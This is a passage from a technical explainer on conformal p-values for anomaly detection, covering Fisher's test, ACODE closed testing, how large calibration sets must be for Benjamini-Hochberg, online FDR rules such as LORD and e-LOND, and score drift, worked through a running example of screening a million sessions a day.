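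Fisher's combination test, the classic choice, adds up −2 log p over the batch and rejects the null hypothesis if the total is too large. For m independent, uniform p-values, the total follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, which has mean 2m and variance 4m.

The test fails on conformal p-values. It uses the sum of all of them, so the small correlations accumulate and multiply the variance by about 1 + m/n. Bates and colleagues showed that for large samples, a test with a nominal error of α has a true error of

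P( Z > z / √(1 + m/n) )

where Z follows a standard normal distribution and z is the value that it exceeds with probability α. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a nominal error of 5% becomes 20.5%. In the running example, with a batch ten times the calibration set, it would be 31%. As the ratio grows, the error approaches 50%. These are averages over calibration sets, and some sets are much worse. At a ratio of three, one set in ten has an error of 71.7% or more, so a team that happened to have it would get a false warning on most days.

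The remedy is to divide the total's distance from its mean of 2m by √(1 + m/n) before comparing the adjusted total with the chi-square distribution. Dividing the total itself would be too conservative, because that would shrink the mean as well. The correction brings the average error back to 5%, but error still varies between calibration sets. At a ratio of three, one set in ten still has an error above 14%.

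Fisher's test is suited to detecting large numbers of weak anomalies, and even a valid version would not help detect the ten in the running example. With 99,999 calibration sessions, the smallest possible p-value adds about 23 to the total, compared with 2 for an average benign session, so ten anomalies with that p-value would raise the total by about 210. The standard deviation of the total from chance alone would be 2,000 if the p-values were independent, but it is over 6,000 because they share a calibration set.

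*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2024) presents ACODE, a method that gives a lower bound on the number of anomalies in a batch. It uses closed testing, which in principle tests every subset of the batch for anomalies. The bound is the size of the batch minus the size of the largest subset that the test doesn't reject. One of the subsets consists of exactly the benign samples, and a test at level α wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. If this subset isn't rejected, the largest unrejected subset is at least as large, so the bound can't exceed the true number of anomalies.

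A batch of 10,000 has far too many subsets to test one by one, but shortcuts exist for the common tests. One such test is the Simes test, which rejects a subset if BH, applied to that subset alone, would raise at least one alarm. For the ten sessions in the earlier table, the largest subset that the Simes test can't reject at the 10% level has eight members, so we can be 90% confident that at least two of the ten are anomalies, although BH raised five alarms. The same calculation works for any part of the batch, including the highest-scoring samples. If at least 30 of the top 50 are anomalies, raising an alarm on all 50 gives an FDP of at most 40%.

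With the Simes test, the bound is above zero only when BH raises an alarm, so it can't reveal a group of anomalies that BH misses altogether. Other tests can detect such a group. ACODE includes Fisher's test and several tests that compare the ranks of the whole batch with those of the calibration set, and it chooses automatically among these tests and among six classifiers. To keep this choice from biasing the result, ACODE pools the calibration and test samples and chooses without using information about which set each sample came from.

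Magnani and colleagues tried it on data from the LHC Olympics 2020, a contest to find unusual particle collisions among ordinary ones. Each batch had 10,000 events, with 10,000 ordinary events for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for choosing the method. The table gives results at 90% confidence.

| True anomalies in the batch | Median lower bound, ACODE | Median lower bound, Simes only | Runs that detected anomalies, ACODE | Runs that detected anomalies, Simes only |
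|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9% | 0% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 0% |
| 500 | 147 | 0 | 79% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 684 | 4 | 98% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 1,164 | 281 | 100% | 95% |

With 500 anomalies, ACODE typically established that at least 147 were present, while BH, applied to the same p-values as the Simes test, would almost never have raised an alarm. The small calibration set partly explains the difference. With 1,000 calibration scores and q = 10%, BH can't raise any alarm in a batch of 10,000 unless at least 100 events score at or near the top of the calibration range. In batches without anomalies, the automatic choice gave a false warning in 9% of runs, within the 10% allowed. Trying all the combinations and keeping the most impressive result would have given a false warning in 15%.

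In a separate simulation, an adversary made each anomaly by drawing three benign samples and keeping the one closest to the detector's decision boundary. None of these samples looked odd individually, but their scores were too similar. Five of the tests failed to detect them, but a sixth, which estimates the shape of the anomalies' score distribution from the data, succeeded.

The particle data also show how many anomalies such a method needs. When 200 of the 10,000 samples in a batch were anomalies, the median bound was zero, even though this prevalence of 2% is 2,000 times that of the running example. Using a fixed classifier and ten times as much training data raised the median bound for 500 anomalies from 147 to 273, but the median for 200 was still zero.

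## How many benign samples the calibration set needs

With n calibration samples, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however extreme the tested sample is. A fixed cut-off α is easy to reach. For example, an operator who can accept about 100 false alarms a day among a million sessions needs a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, for which 9,999 calibration sessions are enough. BH usually needs far more calibration data because its cut-off for a short list of alarms is very low.

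BH raises k alarms among m samples only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m. Since no p-value is below 1/(n + 1), this requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ kq/m, or

n + 1 ≥ m / (kq)

The table applies this to a million sessions with q = 10%.

| Alarms on the list, k | Calibration sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999,999 |
| 10 | 999,999 |
| 100 | 99,999 |
| 1,000 | 9,999 |

### The limit in the running example

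Suppose the team has 100,000 calibration sessions. A benign session has a 1 in 100,001 chance of outscoring all of them, so about 10 of the day's benign sessions do. Even if all 10 anomalies do too, only 20 sessions share the smallest p-value, which is about 1 in 100,000. The BH limit for the 20th p-value is 2 in a million, five times lower, and 100 sessions would have to share the smallest p-value to meet the BH limit. Lowering the threshold to the next calibration score adds about 10 benign sessions but raises the number required by 100. BH therefore raises no alarm, even if the detector scores every anomaly above all the calibration sessions.

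There is an exception, with a chance of about 1 in 5,000. If the highest calibration score is so low that 90 benign sessions score above it, the list reaches 100 and BH flags every session on it, so about 90% of the alarms would be false.

With 999,999 calibration sessions, only about one benign session in the screened data scores higher than all of them. If all 10 anomalies also score higher, 11 sessions have a p-value of 1 in a million. That is below the BH limit of 1.1 in a million for the 11th-smallest p-value, so BH raises 11 alarms, one of them false.

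However, the margin is thin. If nine anomalies and no benign sessions outscore the calibration set, BH raises no alarms because it needs ten such sessions, and the team misses all nine anomalies. If only five anomalies outscore the calibration set, BH raises alarms only when at least five benign sessions do too. The chance of that is about 3%, and at least half of the alarms would then be false.

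The calibration error is also large, because the threshold is the highest calibration score. With one calibration set in 20, the team would average more than three false alarms a day. With ten million calibration sessions, BH would place the threshold near the 11th highest score, and the relative error would fall to about 30%. A team should therefore collect several times the minimum if it can.

The number of calibration samples needed depends on k/m, the share of the batch that raises an alarm. A service with ten times the traffic and the same prevalence of anomalies still needs a million calibration sessions, but it needs ten million if anomalies are ten times rarer.

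Stricter guarantees require more calibration sessions. The Simes correction at δ = 0.1 raises the smallest p-value to about 4.6/n, so a list of 10 alarms would take about 4.6 million calibration sessions. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which controls the FDR under any kind of dependence between p-values, divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. That sum is 14.4 for a million sessions, which raises the requirement to 14.4 million. The split method doesn't need this correction.

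A set this large is also hard to keep free of anomalies. If the team takes a million unchecked sessions from an ordinary day, about 10 of them will be anomalies, probably with very high scores. BH could then raise 10 alarms only if the next day's 10 anomalies all outscored those in the calibration set, which would almost never happen. Only the highest-scoring sessions affect the smallest p-values, so the team can review just the top few hundred and remove the anomalies it finds.

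### Is the minimum enough?

The limit shows when BH must fail, but a calibration set that meets it could still detect fewer anomalies than a perfect one. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, compared BH on conformal p-values with an "oracle" BH that knows the benign distribution exactly. They found that the conformal version begins to match the oracle at about

n ≈ m / (q × max(1, k))

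where k is now the number of anomalies that the oracle would detect. This is nearly the same formula as before, so a calibration set that can resolve the necessary p-values also recovers most of the detection power.

Their simulations support the rule. In batches of 1,000 with q = 20%, they tested 500 weak anomalies, of which the oracle would detect about 250, and 10 stronger ones, of which it would detect about 8. The rule predicts that the conformal version will catch up with the oracle at about 20 calibration samples in the first case and 625 in the second, and it did so at roughly those sizes. When anomalies are common, even 5 or 10 calibration samples can be enough, however large the batch.

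Mary and Roquain proved a weaker result than the rule. For q = 10% and a single detectable anomaly, the rule gives 10 calibration samples per test sample. Their theorem requires more than 1,100 per test sample to guarantee, with 75% probability, that the conformal version finds everything an oracle with a 5% target would find. They describe the boundary as proven only up to constant factors, and the simulations are the reason to use it as stated.

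They also proved that no procedure can match the oracle in general when n is far below m. The proof constructs two situations that are hard to tell apart from the data. In one, any procedure that raises alarms has a high FDR, and in the other, any procedure that raises none misses anomalies that the oracle finds. For example, a few test scores above every calibration score might be anomalies, or benign scores might have a longer tail than the calibration set shows.

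For q = 10%, this theorem rules out a better procedure only when the batch is more than about 580 times the size of the calibration set. In the running example, that means fewer than about 1,700 calibration sessions, so the theorem doesn't rule out a better procedure for a team with 100,000.

Mary and Roquain's work grew out of a search for very faint galaxies in data from MUSE, an instrument on the Very Large Telescope in Chile. The astronomers tested 3.3 million local peaks in brightness. For calibration they used 2.3 million local dips with the sign reversed, assuming that noise produces peaks and dips alike. With q = 20%, this calibration set was large enough for lists of 8 or more detections, and BH made 105. About 3 in 100,000 of the peaks tested were detections, so the method can work when anomalies are nearly as rare as in the running example, provided the calibration set contains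 millions of samples.

### Calibration sizes that waste part of the target

Adding calibration samples can raise the alarm threshold. Suppose a batch has 1,000 samples and q = 10%, so a lone alarm requires p ≤ 1/10,000. With 9,999 calibration samples, any sample that outscores them all qualifies, and a benign sample has exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. With 19,998 calibration samples, a sample must still outscore them all, because the next possible p-value, 2/19,999, is just above the limit. A benign sample's chance of raising an alarm falls to 1 in 19,999, about half of what the target allows, and the higher threshold can miss anomalies. With one more calibration sample, the second-highest score can serve as the threshold, which brings the chance back to 1 in 10,000.

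Mary and Roquain proved that the FDR equals exactly q × m₀/m whenever q(n + 1)/m is a whole number, where m₀ is the number of benign samples among the m screened. In this example, the best calibration set sizes are therefore 9,999, 19,999, 29,999 and so on. Between these sizes the FDR can be lower, but it never falls below half of q × m₀/m once n + 1 reaches m/q.

The loss also shrinks as the list grows. An exact formula for the FDR by Marandon and colleagues replaces the q/m that each benign sample would contribute with the average of

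⌊q(n + 1)K/m⌋ / ((n + 1)K)

where the brackets mean rounding down and K is the number of alarms if that sample is among them. With 19,998 calibration samples, rounding wastes half of the allowance for a list of one but only 5% for a list of 10. In the running example with 999,999 calibration sessions and 10 clear anomalies, the FDR is about 8% instead of 10%.

Choosing the right calibration size is more important for p-values that leave out the added 1s. Mary and Roquain's results explain why. When q(n + 1)/m is a whole number, BH raises the same alarms with or without the added 1s. At other sizes in their simulations, the version without them exceeded its FDR target. Krönert, Hattab and Celisse (2024), in *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection*, use p-values without the added 1s to find anomalies in time series. *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection* (2023) proposes a method for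 tuning the calibration size to control the FDR.

### More data from the wrong source

Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, varied the size of the calibration set. They trained a classifier on simulated particle collisions to pick out those in a narrow range of masses where a new particle might appear. They calibrated it on collisions outside that range, then measured the false-positive rate on ordinary collisions inside it.

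At a cut-off of 5%, the FPR was 8.7% with either 100 or 380,000 calibration samples. Ordinary collisions inside the range tended to score slightly higher than those outside it, so the two groups were not exchangeable, and adding calibration samples only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution. Weighting the calibration samples to resemble the test samples brought the FPR back to about 5% at every calibration set size, but it made the smallest possible p-value about 2.4 times larger.

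They advise choosing the calibration size by the smallest p-value that a single sample has to reach. A p-value of 1 in 1,000 requires about 1,000 samples, and the physicists' standard for a discovery, roughly 3 in 10 million, requires about 3 million. They recommend doubling these numbers when weighting. They had only 380,000 calibration samples, so no single collision could meet the discovery standard. Their own search instead counted how many collisions had p-values below 5%, which doesn't require extreme p-values but can't identify which collisions were unusual.

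Calibrating separately for each group of samples also requires more data, because the smallest possible p-value in a group depends only on how many calibration samples that group has. A team that calibrated separately for 20 countries would need 20 times as many calibration samples to reach the same smallest p-value in each.

### Options for a small calibration set

The package by Hennhöfer and colleagues offers several ways to compute p-values from limited data. The table compares these methods for 2,000 benign samples, half of which the split method uses for training.

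| Method | Smallest p-value | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Split, ordinary p-values | 0.0010 | Exact on average over calibration sets |
| Split, Simes correction with δ = 0.1 | 0.0046 | Holds for the set in use with 90% confidence |
| Cross-validation | 0.0005 | Approximate |
| Split, fitted curve | No lower limit | None for finite samples |

Hennhöfer and colleagues tested the split, resampling and fitted-curve methods on the Shuttle data with 250, 500 and 1,000 benign samples, in 50 trials each. With 250 samples, the split method has 125 for calibration, so BH at q = 10% can't raise any alarms unless it flags at least 8% of the batch. Cross-validation lowers this minimum to 4%. This helps with small datasets, but the team with 100,000 calibration sessions needs ten times as many, and it can't make up that shortfall by using the same data more efficiently.

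Testing smaller batches lowers the requirement much further. Raising a lone alarm in a batch of 1,000 requires only 9,999 calibration sessions at q = 10%, instead of nearly ten million for the whole day. But this in effect returns the team to a fixed cut-off of 1 in 10,000, at which more than 90% of the day's alarms are false, as calculated earlier.

A safer approach is to reduce the number of samples before testing, as the galaxy search did. The telescope data contained more than 300 million points, but the astronomers tested only the local peaks, which made up about a hundredth of the points. The guarantee still held because they prepared the calibration samples in the corresponding way.

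### Adding a random number

Breaking ties with the random number U can also produce p-values below 1/(n + 1), because a sample that outscores the whole calibration set gets a p-value of U/(n + 1). Deng and Fu proved that BH still controls the FDR with these p-values if each sample gets its own independent random number and the benign test scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores.

In the running example with 100,000 calibration sessions, smoothing lets BH raise alarms, but which of the tied sessions it flags is random. Deng and Fu's formula gives the probability of at least one alarm as q(n + 1)/m times the number of sessions tied at the top, or about 1% × 20 = 20%. On a day with an alarm, BH flags 1.5 sessions on average. Half of the 20 tied sessions are benign, and all 20 are equally likely to get the smallest random numbers, so on average half of the flagged sessions are benign.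 The FDR is still 10%, as intended, because the four days in five without an alarm count as zero. Each week, the team finds about one of the 70 anomalies.

Giving the smallest random numbers to the highest-scoring sessions, so that the alarms go to the most unusual ones, breaks the FDR guarantee. Deng and Fu simulated batches of 500 benign samples and 500 anomalies with only 19 calibration samples and an FDR target of 5%. All the anomalies scored almost the same, just above 97% of benign samples. The FDR was 2.5% with independent random numbers, but 30.6% when higher-scoring samples got smaller random numbers, because the roughly 3% of benign samples that scored above every anomaly then got the smallest p-values.

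Smoothing is more useful when the cut-off is close to the smallest possible p-value. In another experiment, Deng and Fu drew benign scores from a standard normal curve and anomaly scores from the same curve shifted up by 1.5. They used a fixed calibration set of 50 samples and tested 200,000 anomalies at a cut-off of 5%. Ordinary p-values detected 37.1% of the anomalies and smoothed p-values detected 41.9%, compared with 44.1% for a test that used the true benign distribution. With a calibration set of 500, smoothing changed the detection rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

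### Fitting a curve to the tail

A fitted curve can assign very different p-values to two samples that both score higher than every calibration sample. The fitted-curve option in Hennhöfer and colleagues' package uses a kernel density estimate, which replaces each calibration score with a small bell curve and averages the curves. Beyond the largest calibration score, the p-value depends almost entirely on the width of the curve around that score.

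The highest of the 19 calibration scores in the earlier example was 94, so a session that scores 110 has a conformal p-value of 0.05. A kernel estimate with a common default width (a standard deviation of 7.3) gives the same session a p-value of about 0.0007, and halving the width lowers it to about 0.0000003. The 19 scores offer little evidence about which kernel estimate is closer to the truth.

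Extreme-value theory provides a less arbitrary curve. For many distributions, the amount x by which a score exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(score > u + x | score > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how slowly the tail falls off. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential exp(−x/σ).

With 100,000 calibration sessions, an engineer might set u so that 1,000 scores exceed it, then fit σ and ξ to those 1,000. For a lone alarm at q = 10%, BH requires a p-value of 1 in 10 million, so the engineer must extrapolate to a level that only 1 in 100,000 of the scores above u would reach. If the true tail is exponential, that level is 11.5σ above u. Even if the Pareto formula is exactly right, a fitting error of one standard error changes the estimated p-value at that level by a factor of about six.

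The formula may also be wrong. Extrapolating beyond the largest calibration score replaces a distribution-free guarantee with an assumption about the tail, which the team can't check against the calibration set because it has no scores there. Suppose 1 benign session in 500,000 comes from a very unusual automated tool and scores far above the rest. A calibration set of 100,000 sessions has an 82% chance of containing none of these sessions. The fitted curve would then give each of them a tiny p-value, and the team would get about two false alarms a day from this tool at almost any cut-off.

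## Alarms on a stream that never ends

BH needs all the p-values in a batch before it can raise any alarm. In the earlier batch of ten sessions, the one with p = 0.034 raised an alarm only because two others had 0.037 and 0.041, so the team would have had to wait if those two had arrived an hour later. A team that wants an alarm as soon as a session ends has to set the cut-off for session t, written α_t, using only the results of earlier sessions. Methods that do this while keeping the FDR below a target are called online. They tend to raise fewer alarms than BH because, as Hennhöfer and colleagues note, they can't use future p-values.

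### An allowance that alarms refill

Foster and Stine proposed the first such method, alpha-investing, in 2008. It starts with a small allowance for errors. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and a test with a higher p-value cut-off uses more. Each alarm restores some of the allowance, because a longer list of alarms can contain more false ones without exceeding the target share.

LORD, a later method of the same kind, has an explicit rule for the cut-off. The operator chooses a starting allowance w₀ below the target q and a decreasing sequence γ₁, γ₂, … that sums to 1. If t₁, t₂, … are the positions of the alarms so far, then

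α_t = w₀γ_t + (q − w₀)γ_(t−t₁) + q Σ_j γ_(t−t_j), where j runs over the second and later alarms

The first term spreads the starting allowance over the whole future stream, and each alarm adds a new amount that the rule spreads in the same way. The table shows six sessions with q = 0.10, w₀ = 0.05 and γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), so the values of γ_t are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on.

| Session | p-value | Cut-off α_t | Alarm? | Allowance afterwards |
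|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.0250 | No | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.0083 | No | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0042 | Yes | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.0275 | No | 0.0350 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.1250 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.0554 | Yes | 0.1696 |

Sessions 2 and 6 have the same p-value, but only session 6 raises an alarm, because two recent alarms have raised the cut-off.

The expected number of false alarms is at most the sum of the cut-offs. LORD keeps this sum at or below q times the number of alarms (or q, if there are none yet). After six sessions the sum is 0.13 and there are three alarms, so the estimated share of alarms that are false is 4.3%. If the p-values of benign samples are independent of all the others, the FDR stays at or below q at every point in the stream.

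SAFFRON adds an online form of Storey's correction. It deducts from the false-alarm budget only for samples whose p-value is above some λ, such as 0.5, and deducts 1/(1 − λ) times as much for those. Anomalies with small p-values use none of the budget. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) reports that this helps only slightly, and typically only when more than half of the samples are anomalies.

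### Alpha-death

Between alarms, LORD's cut-off keeps falling because the rule has to divide a finite allowance among the infinitely many tests in an endless stream. After a long benign stretch, the cut-off is close to zero, and the detector misses even an obvious anomaly. A missed anomaly raises no alarm, so the allowance isn't refilled and the cut-off falls further, a problem statisticians call alpha-death.

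In the running example, anomalies are about 100,000 sessions apart. If the only alarm so far came early in the stream, the sequence from the table sets the cut-off 100,000 sessions later at 1 in 100 billion. Rebjock and colleagues use a standard sequence that falls more slowly, in proportion to log t / (t exp(√log t)), and sets it at about 3 in 100 million. A conformal p-value that small requires more than 30 million calibration sessions. An even slower sequence would lower the cut-offs for the sessions just after an alarm.

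A longer history of alarms raises LORD's cut-offs, but the limit on their sum caps their average. If 11 sessions in every million raise an alarm, the cut-offs average at most 1.1 in a million over the long run. BH has the same limit when it flags 11 sessions in a million, so testing online doesn't reduce the number of calibration sessions the team needs.

### Forgetting old decisions

Rebjock and colleagues avoid alpha-death by changing the error rate. They give an alarm from s samples ago the weight d^s, where d is slightly below 1. With d = 0.99, an alarm counts for 37% after 100 samples and for 0.004% after 1,000. If V_d and R_d are the weighted counts of false alarms and of all alarms, their method limits the average of

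V_d / (R_d + η)

where η is a small positive number that keeps the ratio defined when there are no recent alarms. The modified LORD rule is

α_t = qη max(γ_t, 1 − d) + q Σ_j d^(t−t_j) γ_(t−t_j), where j runs over all earlier alarms

However long ago the last alarm occurred, the cut-off never falls below qη(1 − d).

Simulations tested the rule on streams of 20,000 observations, with anomaly shares from 0.01% to 90% and 100 streams for each share. Benign values came from a standard normal curve, and anomalies from a wider curve with the same centre. With a target of 10% and d = 0.99, the versions with memory decay kept detecting anomalies as they became rarer and controlled the decaying error rate, while detection by ordinary LORD and SAFFRON fell towards zero. The decaying versions had lower precision, but ordinary LORD and SAFFRON appeared very precise at low anomaly shares only because they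 raised almost no alarms.

Another test used monitoring data from servers, where 4.16% of the time points were anomalous. Neither the ordinary nor the decaying rules kept the ordinary FDR very close to its target, but both kept the decaying FDR much closer. At low targets, the decaying rules detected more anomalies. The p-values were crude. They were calculated as if the data were normally distributed, and each time point got the smallest p-value among several measurements. That minimum is not a valid p-value, because a benign time point has several chances of a low one.

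The decaying error rate is much weaker than the ordinary FDR when anomalies are rare. On a stream with no anomalies, every alarm is false, but the rule still meets a 10% target because most of the time there has been no recent alarm and the ratio is near zero. With q = 10%, d = 0.99 and η = 1, the cut-off is at least 1 in 1,000, so the team in the running example would get at least 1,000 false alarms a day on average, and more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Setting d = 0.999 would lower the minimum cut-off to 1 in 10,000, or about 100 false alarms a day. In effect, the team would be using d to set the daily number of false alarms, which a fixed cut-off does more directly.

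### Moving batches

*FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection* (Krönert, Hattab and Celisse, 2023) applies a modified BH procedure to a moving batch, which consists of the new sample and the most recent ones before it. The procedure computes a cut-off from the batch's p-values, and the detector raises an alarm if the new sample's p-value is below that cut-off.

The modification is necessary because ordinary BH can keep the FDR at 10% in every small batch while most of the alarms in the whole stream are false, as in the earlier example with 1,000 batches a day. The modified procedure limits each batch's marginal false discovery rate (mFDR), which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms. If this ratio is at most 10% in every batch, it is also at most 10% for all batches combined. Over a long stream that behaves the same way throughout, the actual share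 of false alarms settles near this combined ratio. The mFDR is therefore often more informative than the FDR for reviewers.

The method assumes independent samples and a single benign distribution. A later version by Krönert and colleagues allows the distribution to change at certain points and reconsiders recent samples, so a session can trigger an alarm after it ends.

With moving batches, the cut-off doesn't shrink as time passes since the last alarm, but it must still be very small when anomalies are rare. In the running example, a batch of 1,000 sessions contains 0.01 anomalies on average. Even with perfect detection, an mFDR of 10% allows only about 0.0011 false alarms per batch, so the cut-off must again be about 1 in a million.

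### Online tests with a shared calibration set

LORD's FDR guarantee requires independent p-values for benign samples. Its mFDR guarantee requires only that a benign sample has at most an α_t chance of a p-value at or below the current cut-off α_t, whatever the past decisions were. Conformal p-values from one reused calibration set meet neither condition. Because they share that set, one false alarm makes another more likely, and LORD also raises its cut-off after an alarm.

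Some online methods tolerate dependence between samples that arrive close together. One from Rebjock and colleagues delays each refill by L samples and controls a decaying form of the mFDR if p-values more than L samples apart are independent. This doesn't help when all the p-values are computed from the same calibration set, because sharing that set makes them dependent however far apart they are.

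One solution is to use the calibration-conditional p-values described earlier, which suit procedures that assume independent p-values. *CAP* (2024), which uses SAFFRON to select samples for prediction intervals, recommends them for rigorous online FDR control, though they require even more calibration data.

A simpler online rule called LOND works with ordinary conformal p-values. Its cut-off is

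α_t = qγ_t(R + 1)

where R is the number of alarms so far. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, cite a proof that LOND controls the FDR under the kind of positive dependence that Bates and colleagues established for conformal p-values. Alpha-death is severe, however, because γ_t depends on the time since the stream began and an alarm only increases the multiplier. After a million sessions and ten alarms, the standard sequence gives a cut-off of about 3 in 100 million.

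Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, instead change the calibration set by adding each benign sample to it after testing. The rank of a new benign score among the earlier ones gives no information about how those ranked among themselves, so the p-values of benign samples are independent. These p-values also become finer as the set grows.

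This requires someone to find out whether each sample was benign before the next one arrives, including samples that raised no alarm. That is realistic if the outcome soon becomes known anyway, but the team in the running example can check only 200 sessions in a million. Adding every session that raised no alarm instead would be unsafe, because it would leave out the highest benign scores.

Even with complete feedback, Lu and colleagues proved control of the mFDR only, and only for a cautious variant in which the only alarms that refill the allowance are confirmed false ones. The proof is limited in these ways because the p-values of anomalies may still depend on those of benign samples. The more natural variant, in which all alarms refill the allowance, kept the FDR below target in their simulations, but they left a finite-sample guarantee for it as an open problem.

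The method also returns the allowance used on samples that later prove to be anomalies. This adds little when anomalies are rare. At a cut-off of 1 in a million, ten confirmed anomalies return 0.00001 in total, while a single alarm under LORD adds 0.10.

### E-values

An e-value is another measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. It is a nonnegative number E that averages at most 1 over benign samples, so a large value suggests an anomaly. It is like the payout of a 1-euro bet that the sample is anomalous, where the bet makes no profit on average if the sample is benign. The probability that a benign sample gets an e-value of 1/α or more is at most α, because otherwise the average would exceed 1.

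Calibration scores can supply e-values directly. A session gets the e-value n + 1 if it scores above all n calibration sessions, and 0 otherwise. If there are no ties, a benign session outscores them all with probability 1/(n + 1), so its e-value averages exactly 1.

The e-BH procedure is the e-value counterpart of BH for a batch of m samples. It finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(kq), and raises an alarm on the k samples with the largest e-values. A short proof shows that it controls the FDR under any dependence. Each false alarm among the k alarms adds 1/k to the FDP. Its e-value E is at least m/(kq), so 1/k is at most qE/m. The FDP is therefore at most q/m times the sum of the e-values of all benign samples. The expected value of that sum is at most m, however the samples depend on each other, so the FDR is at most q.

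Xu and Ramdas used the same argument for e-LOND, which raises an alarm when E_t ≥ 1/α_t, with α_t from the LOND formula. The corresponding method for p-values, r-LOND, has to lower the cut-offs to allow for arbitrary dependence, usually by dividing them by up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. This maximum divisor is about 14 after a million sessions and 20 after a year of a million sessions a day. In simulations with 1,000 tests, e-LOND detected more than r-LOND throughout. Once each test depended on a few hundred of its neighbours, e-LOND also detected more than a version of LORD that ignores results known to be dependent. These comparisons favour e-LOND because the p-values came from data for which e-values are a natural starting point.

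Converting a p-value into an e-value usually loses a lot of evidence. One valid conversion is E = 1/(2√p), which turns a p-value of 1 in a million into an e-value of 500. To raise ten alarms among a million sessions at q = 10%, BH needs p-values of 1 in a million, while e-BH needs e-values of a million. The all-or-nothing e-value above can reach a million with 999,999 calibration sessions. But if a single calibration session scores higher, that e-value drops to zero, while the p-value only doubles.

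Xu and Ramdas also tried e-LOND on a stream of drug candidates, with e-values built from weighted conformal p-values and an FDR target of 50%. Plain e-LOND detected less than every other method they compared, including r-LOND. A version that lowers the required e-value by a random factor detected the most, but its alarms depend partly on chance. E-LOND protects against dependence, but it has the same shrinking cut-offs as LOND and so doesn't prevent alpha-death. Lu and colleagues describe a 2025 extension, e-GAI, that detects more by adjusting the cut-offs as the stream goes on.

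### Combining several calibration splits

E-values are also useful when a team has one stock of benign samples and doesn't want its alarms to depend on how it happened to divide them. *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values* (Bashari, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) repeats the random split into training and calibration sets several times, computes e-values from each split, averages them for each test sample, and applies e-BH. Averaging is valid here because the average of several e-values is still an e-value, even if they are dependent, which is not always true of p-values.

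For each split, a variant of BH sets a score threshold. A sample above the threshold gets the e-value (n + 1)/(1 + c), where c is the number of calibration scores at or above the threshold, and any other sample gets 0. These e-values satisfy a slightly looser condition, that their expected sum over all benign test samples is at most m, which is enough for the e-BH proof.

Bashari and colleagues tested a single run of AdaDetect against a combination of ten splits, using simulated batches of 1,000 samples, 10% of them anomalies. The combination gave more consistent alarms. It detected more anomalies than the single run when they were easy to distinguish but fewer when they were hard to distinguish, because an anomaly that stands out in only some splits gets a low average. The researchers advise caution when a team expects few detections, as is usual when anomalies are very rare.

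### When a fixed daily rate is better

A fixed cut-off on ordinary conformal p-values limits the expected number of false alarms, no matter how the p-values depend on each other, but it doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. It also stays the same through a month with few alarms, when LORD's cut-off would shrink.

The fixed cut-off suits a review team because the team has new review time every day, while LORD's allowance grows only when an alarm occurs. In the running example, with a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, about half of the 200 daily reviews go to false alarms. An FDR target of 10% would limit the team to about one false alarm a day, but the team would need about 100 times as many calibration sessions and would miss every anomaly that scores between the two thresholds.

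Experiments by Rebjock and colleagues also support the simple rule. Their decaying methods achieved roughly the same combinations of precision and detection as fixed cut-offs, while the ordinary online methods detected fewer anomalies at some levels of precision. The researchers see the advantage of their methods as letting users set a precision target in advance, without labelled data. But that target applies to the decaying error rate, which can be low even when almost all alarms are false.

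Online FDR control is more useful when anomalies make up several percent of the stream, or when an alarm triggers an automatic action and the share of mistaken actions matters more than their number. It can also help when anomalies arrive in bursts, because the first alarm raises the p-value cut-off and makes later sessions easier to flag, whereas a fixed cut-off stays the same throughout an attack. But the first alarm still requires a p-value below the cut-off, which is low after a long quiet period.

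## When live traffic differs from the calibration data

The conformal guarantee requires a new benign sample to be exchangeable with the calibration set. Live traffic can break this condition because benign behaviour changes or because of how the team collected its calibration samples. These failures can produce too many or too few false alarms, and more calibration data of the same kind usually doesn't help.

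### Drift

Benign scores drift when a service attracts new users, existing users take up new tasks, or an engineer updates the system the detector monitors. For example, a detector that compares a language model's activations with stored means and standard deviations will give different scores after an update to that model, even if users behave as before.

Suppose benign scores follow a normal curve, and after calibration the whole curve moves up by half a standard deviation.

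| Cut-off α | FPR after the drift | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 12.6 in 100 | 2.5 times |
| 1 in 100 | 3.4 in 100 | 3.4 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 in 1,000 | 4.8 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.4 in 10,000 | 6.4 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3 in 100,000 | 8.3 times |

The increase is larger at lower cut-offs because each step further into a normal curve's tail reduces the probability by a larger factor. At a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the team in the running example would get about 640 false alarms a day instead of 100, over three times its review budget. Even a drift of a quarter of a standard deviation would produce about 260. If the scores had an exponential tail instead, a drift of half a standard deviation would multiply the FPR by about 1.65 at every cut-off.

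False alarms can also increase while the average score barely changes. If a new type of customer accounts for 1,000 of a million daily sessions, and a tenth of those 1,000 exceed the threshold, they add 100 false alarms a day.

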